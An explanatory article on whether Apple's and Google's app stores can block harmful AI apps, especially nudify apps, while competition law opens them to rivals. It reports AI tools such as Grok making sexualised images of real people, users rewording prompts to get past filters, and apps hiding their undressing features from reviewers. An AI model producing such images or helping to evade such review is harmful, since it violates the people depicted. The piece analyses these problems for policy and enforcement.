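# Opening up app stores while relying on them to block harmful AI apps

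## What is a platform gatekeeper, and why is it asked to enforce safety?

Nearly every smartphone runs either Apple's iOS or Google's Android. Each company also runs the main app store for its system, the App Store on iPhones and Google Play on most Android phones outside China. Most apps come from other firms, and phone owners have no practical way to inspect them, so Apple and Google check apps before and after listing them, a process usually called store review.

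Apple and Google can each decide which apps to list in their app stores. Competition authorities and rival developers want to reduce this power because it lets two companies set the terms for anyone who sells software to phone owners. Senators, prosecutors and campaigners want the companies to use it more strictly, most recently against AI apps that make sexual images of real people. Both groups call the companies "gatekeepers" but mean different things by the word.

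### How a phone decides whether an app may run

Both systems rely on code signing. A developer's tools compute a short fingerprint of the app's files and sign it with a secret key. A phone with the matching public key can then confirm that the signature was made with the secret key and that nobody has altered the files since. A certificate ties the key to a name. Together, the signature and certificate show who signed the app, but not that it is harmless. The two systems differ mainly in whose signatures they accept.

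According to Apple's *App code signing process in iOS, iPadOS, tvOS, visionOS, and watchOS*, the core of the iPhone's operating system runs only code signed with a certificate that Apple has issued. To get a certificate, a developer joins Apple's developer program, and Apple verifies the real-world identity of the person or business. The developer then submits the app to the App Store, where it must pass automated and human review, as Apple's *Intro to app security for iOS and iPadOS* describes. The phone keeps checking signatures while the app runs. Apple makes an exception for businesses that write apps for their own staff, but the phone still needs Apple's confirmation the first time someone opens the app. Before the recent laws, Apple could therefore keep an app off practically every iPhone in ordinary use by refusing it. Apple could not keep a service off the web this way, because a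 site opened in the browser needs no signature from Apple.

Android also requires apps to be signed, but developers can make their own certificates "without external assistance or permission", according to its app signing documentation. The signature ties later updates to the same author and helps isolate apps from each other. Users can install apps from any store, a website or even an email attachment, according to Android's *Alternative distribution options*. Installing an app by any route other than the official store is called sideloading. Android blocks it until the user opts in, and since version 8.0 the user has to do so separately for each source. A developer refused by Google therefore lost access to the biggest store on the phone but could still distribute the app by other routes.

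Apple's and Google's systems have recently become more alike. The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) and a Japanese smartphone law have pushed Apple to allow apps to be installed from outside its App Store, though it still subjects them to a baseline check called notarization. Google has announced developer verification, which requires an app's maker to prove its identity before the app can be installed normally, whatever its source. Frey (2025), in *A new layer of security for certified Android devices*, gave September 2026 as the start date in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, with other countries to follow from 2027.

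### One word, two meanings

The psychologist Kurt Lewin coined the term "gatekeeping" in 1947 to describe the wife or mother who decided which foods reached the dinner table (Laidlaw, 2010, *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers*). Lawyers have since used the word in two ways.

In competition law a gatekeeper is a company with power over a market. The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) makes this a formal status with three tests. The company must have a significant impact on the EU's internal market, it must provide a service that is an important gateway for businesses to reach users, and its position must be entrenched or soon to become so. The law presumes that a company passes if it clears certain numbers:

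- annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or a market value of at least €75 billion in the last one, with the same service in at least three member states
- at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU for that service, sustained over three years

Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *22 core platform services for 6 gateekepers* (2023) reproduces the first list of designations, which has separate entries for the operating systems (iOS, Android) and the stores (App Store, Google Play). The tests for designation address concerns about the company that owns the platform and do not consider misconduct by those who use it. A note to the competition committee of the OECD, the intergovernmental economic body, explains that if customers mostly stay inside one company's family of products, that company can dictate the conditions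 on which everyone else reaches them.

The other meaning comes from the law of liability. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should penalise people who neither commit a wrong nor profit much from it but could have stopped it. Standard cases are the accountant whose client commits fraud and the employer who might hire workers illegally. Kraakman used the term "gatekeeper liability" for the subset of cases where a private party can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate. A gatekeeper in this sense need not be dominant, so even a small-town auditor can be one.

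Apple became a gatekeeper in both senses in 2023. In April the European Commission designated the App Store a "very large online platform" under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on illegal content and platform risk. Apple's *Report on Risk Assessment and Risk Mitigation Measures* (2023) describes the resulting duties. Apple must assess at least once a year how the store might contribute to systemic risks, including the spread of illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to minors, and take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks it finds. In September the Commission added the store to the DMA list.

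### When enforcement through a gatekeeper works

Kraakman didn't think that governments should conscript every bystander who could help. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, reproduces the four conditions that Kraakman set:

1. The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties on the wrongdoers do not deter it.
2. Private gatekeepers lack sufficient incentive to stop it on their own.
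3. The gatekeeper can and will stop it reliably, "regardless of the preferences and market alternatives of wrongdoers".
4. Legal rules can induce the gatekeeper to detect it at reasonable cost.

Kraakman also counted the cost to innocent third parties who have to pass through the same gate.

App stores fit the first condition fairly well. Frey describes anonymous fraudsters who come back with another harmful app after Google takes one down, and threats of prosecution do little against people nobody can find. App stores fit the second condition less clearly. Apple and Google have a reputation to protect, but they also take commission on digital sales, so they are less detached from the wrongdoer's business than Kraakman's bystander. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a map of the technologies behind AI-made sexual images, reports that both companies removed dozens of "nudifier" apps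 after press coverage. This is equally consistent with weak incentives and with reviewers who tried to catch the apps but missed them.

The two meanings of "gatekeeper" conflict over the third condition. Suppose a phone has only one app store, whose reviewers catch nine in ten nudify apps (apps that use AI to make nude or sexual images of a real person from an ordinary photograph) and wrongly refuse one honest app in ten. A nudify app has a 10% chance of getting in, and an honest developer has a 10% chance of losing every customer who owns that phone. If two more stores open with equally accurate reviewers who decide independently, and every developer applies to all three, the nudify app's chance of getting into at least one store rises to about 27%, while the honest developer's chance of being refused by all three falls to one in a thousand. These numbers are made up, real reviewers tend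 to make the same mistakes, and an app that only a small store carries will reach fewer people, but the direction of the effect is hard to avoid. A store can block an app everywhere only if developers have no other way to distribute it, and competition law aims to end that exclusivity. Each rival store that the law lets in is one of the "market alternatives" in Kraakman's third condition.

A company can therefore defend its exclusivity on safety grounds, and sometimes it is right. In its fight with the game maker Epic, Google told the US Supreme Court that an order to help rival stores would have it endorsing stores that "might be full of harmful content". Landis, Bietti and Park (2026), in *"Security vs. Interoperability" Arguments*, quote the filing and concede the point about malware, but deny that it settles whether regulators should back off. They separate engineering concerns from vetting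 concerns. Roughly, engineering concerns are about whether two systems can connect securely, and vetting concerns are about who checks the outsiders and how well. Disputes over rival app stores are largely about vetting, and a judge can't resolve them by deferring to the platform's technical expertise, because the platform has a financial stake in the answer. Landis and colleagues also warn against treating every such argument as a pretext.

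Laidlaw raises another objection, that private gatekeepers aren't agents of the state and aren't bound by the public-service norms that apply to officials, although their decisions affect other people's freedom of expression. In *The New Gatekeepers*, the legal scholar Rory Van Loo regards large firms as a promising tool for regulators who are short of resources, but warns that poor design would create a wide area of unaccountable authority. In Zittrain's reading, American courts and legislators mostly added duties where a company was already monitoring for its own purposes, which would cover app store review. But Zittrain, who is warier than Van Loo, opposed orders that would make operating-system makers disable other people's software, arguing that such a power too easily turns a short-term panic into a lasting restriction.

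### What makes an AI app hard to check

A harmful AI app is one whose AI functions cause serious harm. The standard example is a nudify app, which turns photos of people into fake nudes. Such an app may contain no malware and do exactly what its buyer expects, but it harms the person in the photo, who never installed it.

Kraakman's fourth condition, detection at reasonable cost, is hard to meet here because the AI usually isn't in the app. A developer can reach a model through an API, a connection over which one program sends requests to another. According to *Understanding the Challenges and Opportunities of Generative AI Apps* (2025), this spares the developer from hosting the model on the phone. In *LLMs in Mobile Apps*, Hau, Hassan and Zhou (2025) searched the code-sharing site GitHub for Android apps that use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and read the source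 code of the 149 they found. Of these, 132 (89%) called a model vendor's API, and only a handful ran a model on the phone, where memory and processing power are limited. The sample consists of open-source projects, most of them chatbots and at least half the work of one person, so the figure is not an estimate for commercial nudify apps. But the same hardware limits push image generators towards servers too.

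An app that runs its model on a remote server does little on the phone itself. The user picks a photograph, the app uploads it, the server runs the model, and the app displays the result. The installed code contains a photo picker, an upload routine and probably a payment page, much like the code of a legitimate photo editor. The remote model and the instructions and filters around it determine what the service will do, and the developer can change all of them overnight without submitting a new version. The app's signature stays valid because the signed files on the phone haven't changed. Zittrain anticipated this in 2006, writing of software that becomes a service, "tuned and re-tuned near-instantly by its author".

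Kraakman, as Zittrain summarises him, distinguishes a "bouncer", who turns people away on simple grounds, from a "chaperone", who has a continuing relationship with a client and watches what the client does. An app store acts mostly as a bouncer when it reviews a submission, but the behaviour of a remote model calls for something closer to a chaperone.

What each check examines therefore matters. Some checks look for malicious code, such as a password-stealing routine. The evidence is often in the app's files, where a scanner can look for it no matter who distributes the app. Other checks establish who made the app. Frey compares Google's developer verification to an airport ID check, which is separate from bag screening, and adds that Google will not be reviewing the app's content. An identity check can help police find a developer or help a store keep one out, but a registered company can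 run a nudify service under its own name. A check for harmful output has to establish what the service produces when people use it, which neither a code scan nor an identity check does.

Testing an app's output directly is difficult. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026), a paper on laws against non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material, considers an app store that wants to ban nudification services but keep general-purpose image editors. The obvious test is to give each app a photograph and ask it to undress the person, but if the app complies, the test may itself create an illegal image. Capability is also a poor way to separate the two, because someone can combine a general tool for filling in part of a picture with a small add-on trained on one particular person, and it's unclear how much of the result to attribute to each.

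Prosecutors may have to rely on context to prove what a model was for, such as where it circulated and how its makers advertised it. A store could do the same, and that is probably enough for an app advertised as an undressing tool. It won't help much with a general-purpose product. Campaigners have criticised both stores for continuing to carry the social network X and Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, and neither app is advertised as a nudifier.

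## How well do Apple and Google keep harmful AI apps out of their stores?

Evidence from 2026 suggests that Apple and Google don't screen apps well enough to keep nudify apps out of their stores, although nobody outside the two companies can say what share gets past review. Nudify apps are the best-measured kind of harmful AI app because they are easy to test. A researcher uploads a picture of a woman who doesn't exist and sees whether the app undresses her. Other harms, such as a chatbot encouraging a teenager's eating disorder, take longer to provoke and are harder to score.

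Both stores banned nudify apps before anyone began counting them. Google Play prohibits apps that "claim to undress people or see through clothing", while Apple relied on a vaguer ban on "overtly sexual or pornographic material". The 2026 studies therefore mostly tested how well the stores enforced their rules.

### Three searches of the stores

In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a US watchdog, searched both stores for words such as "nudify" and "undress". It tested dozens of the apps that came up, and dozens more from a list that the broadcaster CNBC had shared. *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores* lists 55 apps on Google Play and 47 on the App Store that could show a woman naked, partly naked, or in a bikini or similar clothing. These were 64 different apps, 38 of them in both stores.

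The testers used AI-made pictures of women. With image and video generators, they uploaded a picture of a clothed woman and asked the app to show her without clothes. With face-swap apps, they tried to put her face on a nude body. They used only free features, and where an app had none, they seem to have judged it by the templates on its home screen.

One app had a template that removed the woman's clothes with a single tap, and another had a template called "tear clothes" on its home screen. A video generator with more than 10 million downloads prohibited sexual content in its terms of service but made a topless video on request. The Polish developer of a dress-up app agreed that it "should not behave in this way" and released an Android update with stricter filters. One app refused a topless request on the iPhone, with a content warning, but complied on Android. Apple's rules may have had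 some effect on its developer, though a single app is weak evidence.

This makes it hard to say exactly what the reviewers got wrong. A template named after tearing clothes should have stood out, unless the developer added it to the menu after approval. A reviewer who doesn't ask a general video generator for something abusive will see a harmless app and approve it in good faith.

In April the Tech Transparency Project tested what people find when they search for such apps. *Dangerous by Design* describes how the group used new accounts on an iPhone and an Android phone, searched for seven terms, noted the autocomplete suggestions after every keystroke, and tested the top ten results, including ads. The searches turned up 46 different apps in Apple's store and 49 in Google's. Roughly 40% of them could show women nude or scantily clad, according to *TTP Report* (2026), a press release from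 the group's parent organisation, Campaign for Accountability. Android Authority (2026) gives the counts as 18 at Apple and 20 at Google.

The stores' own search tools helped users find nudify apps. Apple's search box completed a few letters of an adult query into a longer phrase that returned several nudify apps in the top ten results. Google's suggestions led to fewer. 404 Media's *App Stores Push Users Toward Nudify Apps, New Research Shows* reports that the top result in three of the Apple searches was an ad for a nudify app. Google showed a row of ads for some of the most explicit apps in the study. Thirty-one of the apps had ratings that made them available to minors, according to IBTimes UK's *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans*.

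The ads are more awkward for Apple than the listings, because Apple sells and places every ad in its store and has a separate policy against ads with adult themes. The advertised nudify apps therefore got past two sets of rules. Apple's staff may not have known what the apps did, since an advertiser can make a nudify app look like any other photo editor.

For the third study, the Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify* (October 2026), researchers set up four accounts for an imaginary 13-year-old American boy, two with Apple and two with Google, and turned on parental controls for one account at each company. They searched for 14 terms from each account, then downloaded and tested the first 15 apps from each search. This time they also paid for premium features when necessary.

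They found 135 different apps. By then both stores had blocked searches for "nudify", "undress", "deepnude" and "deepfake", at least for accounts of that age, but ordinary searches for video generators or face swaps still led to apps that could do the same thing. As recently as January, a search for "nudify" on the App Store had brought up an ad for one of the apps.

EconoTimes' *Teen Test Accounts Reached 135 Sexualized Image Apps on Apple, Google Stores* (2026) reports that on Apple's store, the test account without parental controls could get 61 of the sexualized image apps, and the account with controls could get 24. On Google's store, the account without controls could get 47 and the account with them 51, so Google's controls made no visible difference.

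Parental controls can let harmful AI apps through because they rely on age ratings, which Apple and Google base largely on what developers report about their own apps. Képernyőidő's *Négyéveseknek is ajánlott volt olyan alkalmazás, amellyel hamis meztelen képeket lehet készíteni* (2026), an article on a Hungarian site about children's screen use, describes a face-swap app that produced a fully nude picture from a short instruction but had an Apple rating of four and over. Researchers testing these controls played the parent and approved any download whose rating allowed it for a 13-year-old, so the test measured how far ratings mislead parents. A parent who looked up each app might have done better. The linked parent accounts also got no alert when the researchers bought premium features with gift cards. Apple said this should not have happened and that it was investigating.

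### What 5.5 billion downloads measure

Each study came with download and revenue totals from AppMagic, a firm that analyses the app market.

| Study (2026) | Apps counted | Downloads | Revenue | Removals reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 55 Google Play, 47 App Store | 705 million | $117 million | 31 by Google, 27 or 28 by Apple |
| April | 20 Google Play, 18 App Store | 483 million | $122 million | "many" by Google |
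| October | 135 across both stores | 5.5 billion | $3.9 billion | 6 by Google, 25 by Apple |

Between January and October, downloads of the listed apps rose almost eightfold and their revenue more than thirtyfold. The October list included some very large general-purpose products, which raised the average downloads per app from about 11 million to about 41 million, so these increases can't be growth in the nudify business. Képernyőidő names the video editor CapCut and the photo editor Picsart among these products. Grok was apparently on the list too, since *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (Sherman, 2026) gives it as an example of the apps behind the $3.9 billion.

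The totals include downloads and subscriptions from everyone who used these apps, whether they wanted to trim a holiday video in CapCut or make a fake nude of a classmate. One person can also account for several downloads, since people replace phones and reinstall apps. The figures don't measure how many sexual images people made, or how many teenagers made them.

The Tech Transparency Project attributes the $3.9 billion in revenue to the apps, though Sherman, who works for the feminist campaign group UltraViolet, writes that Apple and Google made it themselves. The stores take up to 30% of in-app purchases, so their share would be at most about $1.2 billion, and much of that presumably came from ordinary editing.

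The October count also depends on a wide definition of a "nudify" app. It includes apps that could put a clothed woman in a bikini or lingerie, and the group did not say how many of the 135 could produce full nudity. Apple objected to calling some of the editing apps nudifiers, and Képernyőidő thinks the objection was reasonable. There is still a decent argument for the wide definition, because much of the scandal over Grok in January concerned pictures of women and girls in bikinis and underwear, made without their consent just as nude pictures would have been. But readers who see "135 nudify apps" will picture 135 tools for undressing people, which is narrower than what the group counted.

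The number of apps, however, is probably too low. In the April and October studies, the group tested only the first ten or fifteen results of a handful of searches, so it would have missed apps further down the list and apps that people reach through ads on social networks.

Research on face-swap apps by Alaa Daffalla, Sarah Chao and Eric Zeng came closer to a proper rate. According to 林 (2026), *日常AI工具暗藏性深偽功能 研究揭廣告與商店審核漏洞*, a Taiwanese news report on their preprint, they identified 420 such apps, tested the 155 that met their criteria, and found that 109 of those (70%) allowed a nude swap with all four sets of test images. This suggests that face-swap apps usually lack a safeguard against such swaps. But most of these apps are dual-use tools, so the 70% doesn't show how often reviewers miss apps built to undress people.

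### Apps that show reviewers something else

Some developers go further and hide the function. Paul Bouchaud of AI Forensics, a non-profit research group, examined one Android app for the report *Advertised by Design*. The app's Google Play page offered hairstyles and outfits, and people who installed it from there got those features. People who arrived through an ad on one of Meta's platforms could get a second interface, loaded from the web, that made sexual images. WIRED's own investigation of the network, published on 2 November 2026, described an app that used the same method while appearing to offer pet portraits. *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026) describes others presented as language tutors or workout coaches.

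AI Forensics linked 444 app records to the network by following the ads and the configuration of the websites behind them. Gangwar describes more than 400 apps and websites as freely available in the two stores, but that is probably an overstatement because, as 林 explains, the 444 were not necessarily all listed at the same time. On 11 September 2026 AI Forensics could still find 27 of them on Google Play and 21 on the App Store. WIRED reported that Google had removed most of the apps before the magazine contacted it, so Google had either been finding them without outside help or had reacted to complaints that never became public.

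AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network hiding sexually abusive* (2026) reports that Apple removed 19 apps after journalists gave it the web domains involved. Apple said the apps "complied with our rules when we reviewed them" and that the developers later changed the website each app pulled its content from.

An app could plausibly pass review and show harmful content later, since a developer can change what a server sends without submitting a new version. A reviewer might approve a pet-portrait editor that displays something else a month later. Apple can't just forbid apps to change their content this way, because honest developers do it all the time. A shop changes its front page for Christmas, and a news app would be useless if it could only show articles that existed on the day of review.

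Apple's account differs slightly from the researchers', and the difference affects what a store could do. If the developer swaps the content after approval, a store can catch the change by retesting listed apps periodically. If both versions exist at once and the server controls who sees which, a retest may show the same harmless editor. The store then has to reach the app the way its customers do, or look for evidence outside the app.

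The operators had to advertise their hidden features to make money from them, which left plenty of evidence. AI Forensics found more than 84,000 ads since January 2026 that matched the network's pattern. Meta told WIRED that it had acted against 11,600 ad accounts tied to the domains and blocked 209 apps from advertising, but it had evidently missed a good deal too, even though the explicit material was in its own ad system. The case suggests that the need to advertise limits how well operators can conceal such features, though neither Apple nor Google examines ads when it reviews an app's code. Both companies could presumably do what AI Forensics did with far better data, since they know which developer accounts share payment details and which apps call the same servers.

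Apple's explanation doesn't account for all the apps in the earlier studies. The dress-up app with the Polish developer and the general video generators that undressed a test picture on the first request had no hidden features, so a reviewer could have found the problem by trying them. The explanation partly fits the apps that kept their sexual features behind a subscription, because a reviewer who tests only the free version sees an ordinary editor.

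### What happened to the apps afterwards

Apple and Google usually acted within days of receiving a list of harmful apps. In January, Apple told CNBC that it had removed 28 of the listed apps, though the Tech Transparency Project counted 27, and it warned other developers that their apps could also be removed. Google first said it had suspended several, and hours later it had removed 31. Each company removed somewhat more than half of the listed apps in its store. In April, Google said it had suspended many of the apps and was still investigating.

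On 17 July, *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action* (Tate, 2026) reported that the city attorney had sent both companies cease-and-desist letters that month about 13 apps. These letters are demands, usually followed by a lawsuit if the recipient does nothing, rather than orders as the headline says. By the next day Apple had taken down several nudify apps, according to *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone* (Pal, 2026). The stores had kept listing these apps after two widely reported studies on the same subject, and it took the city attorney's threat to get them removed.

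The companies' response in the autumn was weaker. By 28 September Apple had removed 25 of the apps from the third study and Google six, together less than a quarter of the 135. The most likely reason is that the longer list included general-purpose editors, which neither company was going to remove for having a bikini filter. Even so, Google removed very few apps compared with the 47 and 51 that the two Google test accounts could download. Google said it had suspended the apps that broke its rules and restricted related search terms, but it did not publish an explanation for each app.

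Removing an app from a store stops new installations, but the apps that the researchers had already downloaded kept working. Since the images come from the developer's server, the service continues for existing customers, who may have paid for a year in advance. For a general-purpose app, fixing the problem is often better than removing the app. The Polish developer tightened its filters, another company said it had removed or restricted templates that could pass as sexually suggestive, and the developer of the face-swap app rated for four-year-olds said it had tightened its filters and asked for a higher age rating.

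On 16 October, three days after the Tech Transparency Project asked it to comment on the third study, Apple revised the guidelines that its reviewers apply. Moon (2026), in *Apple updates App Store rules to ensure it doesn't offer AI nudify*, reported this as a tightening of the rules on AI-made intimate images. Apps must now prevent and remove non-consensual intimate imagery, including images made with AI. The Tech Transparency Project reports that Apple also tightened its rule against "hidden, dormant, or undocumented features" and specified that developers may not hide an app's real purpose during review and reveal harmful features after approval. In a statement to the group, Apple called this "a malicious tactic known as bait-and-switch" and said that it removes developers who do it.

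Sherman says the change adds almost nothing, because Apple's existing rules already prohibited these apps. That is mostly right about what the rules forbid, but the new wording may still help in two ways. The maker of an ordinary image editor now has a duty to stop users from making these images with it, so it can no longer defend itself by saying that its product isn't pornographic. The clearer ban on hidden features also makes it easier for Apple to expel a developer for the concealment alone, without arguing about how explicit the pictures were. But Apple can enforce that ban only after someone finds the feature, and the network that WIRED described hid its features from reviewers while the older ban on undocumented functions was in force.

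### Why neither side's numbers give a miss rate

Apple defends its store review by citing the large number of apps it removes and rejects. In 2024 it removed 37,000 apps for fraud and rejected 115,000 for unsafe experiences, according to MacRumors' *Apple Calls Out EU for Contradictory App Store Rules*. It also rejected 320,000 submissions that copied other apps, were spam or misled users. It turned away 139,000 developer enrolments and closed 146,000 developer accounts over fraud concerns. Google reported blocking 2.36 million apps that broke its rules in 2024, and 1.75 million in 2025.

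These figures show that review does a great deal of work. They can't show how much it misses. The miss rate is the number of bad apps that got through, divided by all the bad apps that developers submitted:

miss rate = missed ÷ (missed + caught)

Watchdogs have counted some of the harmful apps that the stores missed, and the companies have counted what they caught, but the two counts don't cover the same thing. Suppose a store missed 47 nudify apps in a year. If its reviewers rejected 53 others, they missed 47% of the total, but if they rejected 4,653, they missed 1%. Apple's published figures are consistent with either rate, because they don't separate nudify apps from other "unsafe experiences". Apple also counts rejections rather than distinct apps, and a developer may submit the same app several times until it passes.

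Another problem with Google's totals is that they don't show why they fell by about a quarter from 2024 to 2025. Perhaps fewer bad developers tried because Google had become better at keeping them out, or perhaps its reviewers caught a smaller share.

The "missed" figure is no more reliable. It undercounts harmful apps because the researchers tested only the top search results and could easily have overlooked a well-hidden app. It also includes general editors, which makes it too high as a count of tools made for undressing people. Many studies of this kind also use search terms chosen to find offending apps. In the April results, 40% of apps could undress a woman, but those results came from searches for words like "undress", so the share across the whole store must be far smaller.

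An outside body could measure how common nudify apps are among the photo and video apps in a store by drawing a random sample, installing the apps as ordinary customers do, paying for the premium features and testing them with invented faces. Measuring what reviewers miss would require submitting dummy apps with known faults and counting how many are approved, much as airport authorities test screening with fake weapons in luggage. Apple and Google can run such tests on themselves, and perhaps do, but they have published no results for nudify apps.

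Comparing two independent searches is an easier way to estimate the total. If one team finds 50 apps and another finds 40, and 20 are on both lists, there are probably about 100 in total (50 × 40 ÷ 20). If both teams rely on the store's search ranking, though, they will tend to find the same apps and the estimate will be too low.

Without numbers like these, neither Apple's rejections nor the billions of downloads show whether Apple's control of the iPhone protects people from nudify apps. The studies do show that until late 2026, a person who wanted such an app, even a 13-year-old, could find one in either official store in a few minutes.

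### Apps inside apps

Some AI apps contain thousands of chatbots made by their users. On services such as OpenAI's GPT Store, Poe and Character.AI, a user can write instructions for a language model, name the result and offer it to everyone else as a custom chatbot. Apple and Google review the host app but not each chatbot published on it, and a popular host may gain more chatbots in a week than a store's reviewers could try.

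The largest early survey is *On the (In)Security of LLM App Stores*, a 2024 paper by Xinyi Hou, Yanjie Zhao and Haoyu Wang. They collected about 786,000 of these custom apps from six services over five months and screened them with automated tools. About 16,000, or 2%, produced harmful content such as hate speech or encouragement of self-harm, and about 15,000 had misleading descriptions. Another 616 could help write malware or phishing messages, among other things. The models and the moderation on those services have changed a lot since then, so the percentages are out of date, but someone still has to check the custom apps, and the phone's app store doesn't.

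In the nudify apps of 2026, a template that a developer adds to the menu from a server works rather like a small app inside a bigger one. It has a name, a picture and a single function, and it reaches users without a new review. The second interface in the AI Forensics case was practically a whole app, delivered as a web page within an approved one.

Apple's guidelines already held developers liable for the chatbots, plug-ins and mini apps offered inside their products, and the October revision extends this responsibility to intimate images. For a large AI company, this could work better than anything Apple can do itself, because the company can see the instructions behind each chatbot and filter what the model produces, while Apple sees neither the instructions nor the output. The rule may achieve little with a two-person firm that rents its model from someone else. In both cases, it depends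 on Apple's willingness to remove apps whose developers fail to comply, which is much easier with an obscure photo editor than with X, which has Grok built in.

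## What happens when a store confronts a powerful AI developer or a government?

Most of the developers in the last section had little bargaining power. A firm with one photo app depends on its listing, so it fixes the app or disappears. The same threat may be less effective against a company with its own website, a large following and money for lawyers. A government can also put more pressure on Apple and Google than a campaigner can, and may want lawful apps removed. Several disputes since 2025 show how the stores responded to powerful developers and to governments.

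### Apple's private warning to Grok

People can use Grok, xAI's chatbot, in its own app, on the web or inside X. Around the start of 2026, X users found that it would sexualise photographs of real people, including children, on request. *Apple Threatens Removal of Grok AI App Over Sexualized Deepfake Scandal*, an AI-written summary in the OECD's incident monitor, reports that the campaign group CCDH documented millions of sexualised images.

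In January three Democratic senators, Ron Wyden, Ed Markey and Ben Ray Luján, wrote to the heads of Apple and Google, asking both companies to remove X and Grok at once and keep the apps out until Musk dealt with the problem (Senator Ron Wyden's office, *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*). On 14 January, 28 campaign groups asked Google in a letter to ban Grok, arguing that it broke Google Play's policy on restricted content (UltraViolet, *Coalition of 28 Digital Rights, Child Safety, and Women's Rights Organizations*, 2026).

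Apple said almost nothing in public, and both apps stayed in its store. In April, NBC News obtained the reply that Apple had sent the senators on 30 January. 9to5Mac's *Apple reportedly threatened to remove Grok from the App Store* quotes it at length. Apple gave this account:

1. After receiving complaints and seeing news coverage, Apple found that X and Grok both broke its guidelines. It told the developers to produce a plan for better content moderation.
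2. The company submitted an update to Grok, and Apple rejected it because the "changes didn't go far enough".
3. The developers submitted new versions of both apps. Apple decided that X had "substantially resolved its violations", but it rejected Grok again and warned that it could remove the app.
4. After more discussion and more changes, Apple concluded that Grok had "substantially improved" and approved it.

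Apple's rejection of the update did not stop Grok from making images, because the model runs on xAI's servers and the existing app kept working as before. Apple's leverage was the prospect of removing the app, plus the nuisance to xAI of being unable to ship other improvements in the meantime.

The exchange shows that Apple can act as Kraakman's chaperone when it wants to. It followed one developer, xAI, through several rounds and, unless it took the company's word for the fixes, judged what the model produced as well as what the code did. But Apple has not published its tests or explained how much improvement counted as "substantial".

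Apple also acted under a vague rule. According to The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store*, the guidelines it applied prohibit "offensive, insensitive, upsetting" content. Apple did not add its explicit rule on non-consensual intimate images until October.

Much less is known about Google. iDrop News' *The Grok-Apple Standoff* notes that neither Apple nor Google had published a reply to the senators, and only Apple's reply leaked. Google kept both apps in its store. It may also have pressed xAI privately, but there is no public evidence that it did. In December Sherman was still criticising both companies for hosting Grok.

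### Did the changes work?

In January, xAI limited image editing to paying subscribers, restricted edits to pictures of real people, and blocked image generation in some countries. MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* probably gives Apple too much credit by describing it as the instigator of these changes. Apple's guidelines are much the same everywhere, so the country-specific blocks look more like a response to national regulators, several of whom were also pursuing xAI that month. Because Apple's threat and the regulators' pressure came at the same time, nobody outside the companies can separate their effects.

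NBC News found in April that Grok was producing significantly fewer sexualised images than in January, but it documented dozens of cases in the previous month. Some users had reworded their requests to get around the restrictions and put women in towels, sports bras or bunny costumes. X replied that it strictly prohibits using its tools to undress real people and that it continuously monitors public usage.

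The fall is encouraging, but it is hard to attribute to the separate Grok app, which Apple found most troublesome. As MacRumors describes the finding, it covers images that Grok made and people then posted to X. Journalists can search public posts, but they can't see what someone makes in the Grok app and saves to a phone or sends to a classmate. The best evidence of improvement therefore concerns X, which Apple had accepted a round earlier while it held out for more changes to Grok.

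The pressure seems to have reduced the flood of publicly posted pictures, which did a good deal of harm because the victims and everyone they knew could see them. It probably did less to reduce private use.

### The senators' argument about safety

Apple and Google have defended their control over phones by arguing that people are safer getting apps from an official store than by sideloading. The senators also wrote in their letter that doing nothing about Grok would "undermine your claims in public and in court".

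The argument works well against a broad version of the companies' claim. If Apple says it needs control over what runs on an iPhone to protect people from dangerous software, it is reasonable to ask how it uses that control when the danger is widely reported. A store that carries Grok protects people from it no better than a phone without app store controls would.

The senators' argument is weaker against the narrower claim that stores catch more malware than users could avoid on their own. A store could handle Grok badly and still be much better than the open web at stopping apps that steal passwords. Apple had also taken at least some action by issuing a private warning, but nobody outside knew about it when the senators wrote their letter. The senators could fairly reply that users had no way to know about it either.

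Another difficulty is that the argument gives companies an incentive to remove apps. A company that has to prove its control is useful can do so most easily by listing apps it has taken down, and the easiest apps to take down belong to people who can't fight back. The senators contrasted the delay over Grok with the speed at which both companies had removed apps for reporting immigration raids. They meant that the stores could act quickly when they wanted to, but the example also raises the concern that stores will use quick removals against developers who can't fight back.

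The three senators wrote again on 18 November 2026, this time to Meta as well, about nudify apps that evade the stores' bans. *Wyden, Markey, Lujan Question Tech Companies Over Proliferation of 'Nudify' Apps* (2026), from Senator Ron Wyden's office, quotes their questions about whether Apple and Google can identify repeat offenders and monitor apps after approving them. Apple disputed the claim that teenagers can still get such apps from its store, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple responds to U.S. senators over 'nudify' apps on the App Store* (2026).

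### A threat from a company that was suing Apple

When Apple threatened to remove Grok, Musk's companies were already suing Apple. Their lawsuit, filed in 2025, accused it of suppressing apps like Grok in the App Store (Bonk, 2026, *Elon Musk's X Corp and SpaceXAI just moved to dismiss their lawsuit*). Removing Grok would have given them a new example. Apple hasn't said that the case influenced it, but any competent lawyer would have pointed out the risk, and a series of documented warnings is easier to defend in court than a sudden ban.

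In September 2026 the companies dropped their claims against Apple but kept those against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Constantin (2026) reports in *xAI dismisses its Apple claims, with no terms disclosed* that the terms are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether any deal covered Grok's treatment in the store.

People worried about harmful AI apps can argue that the lawsuit made Apple timid. Those worried about competition can argue that Apple should hesitate before banning a chatbot, because it controls which chatbots reach iPhones and has commercial interests in chatbots itself. The case for acting against Grok in January 2026 was very strong because some of the images showed children. In a less clear case, an outsider would struggle to tell a safety decision from a commercial one.

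### DeepSeek and the European data protection authorities

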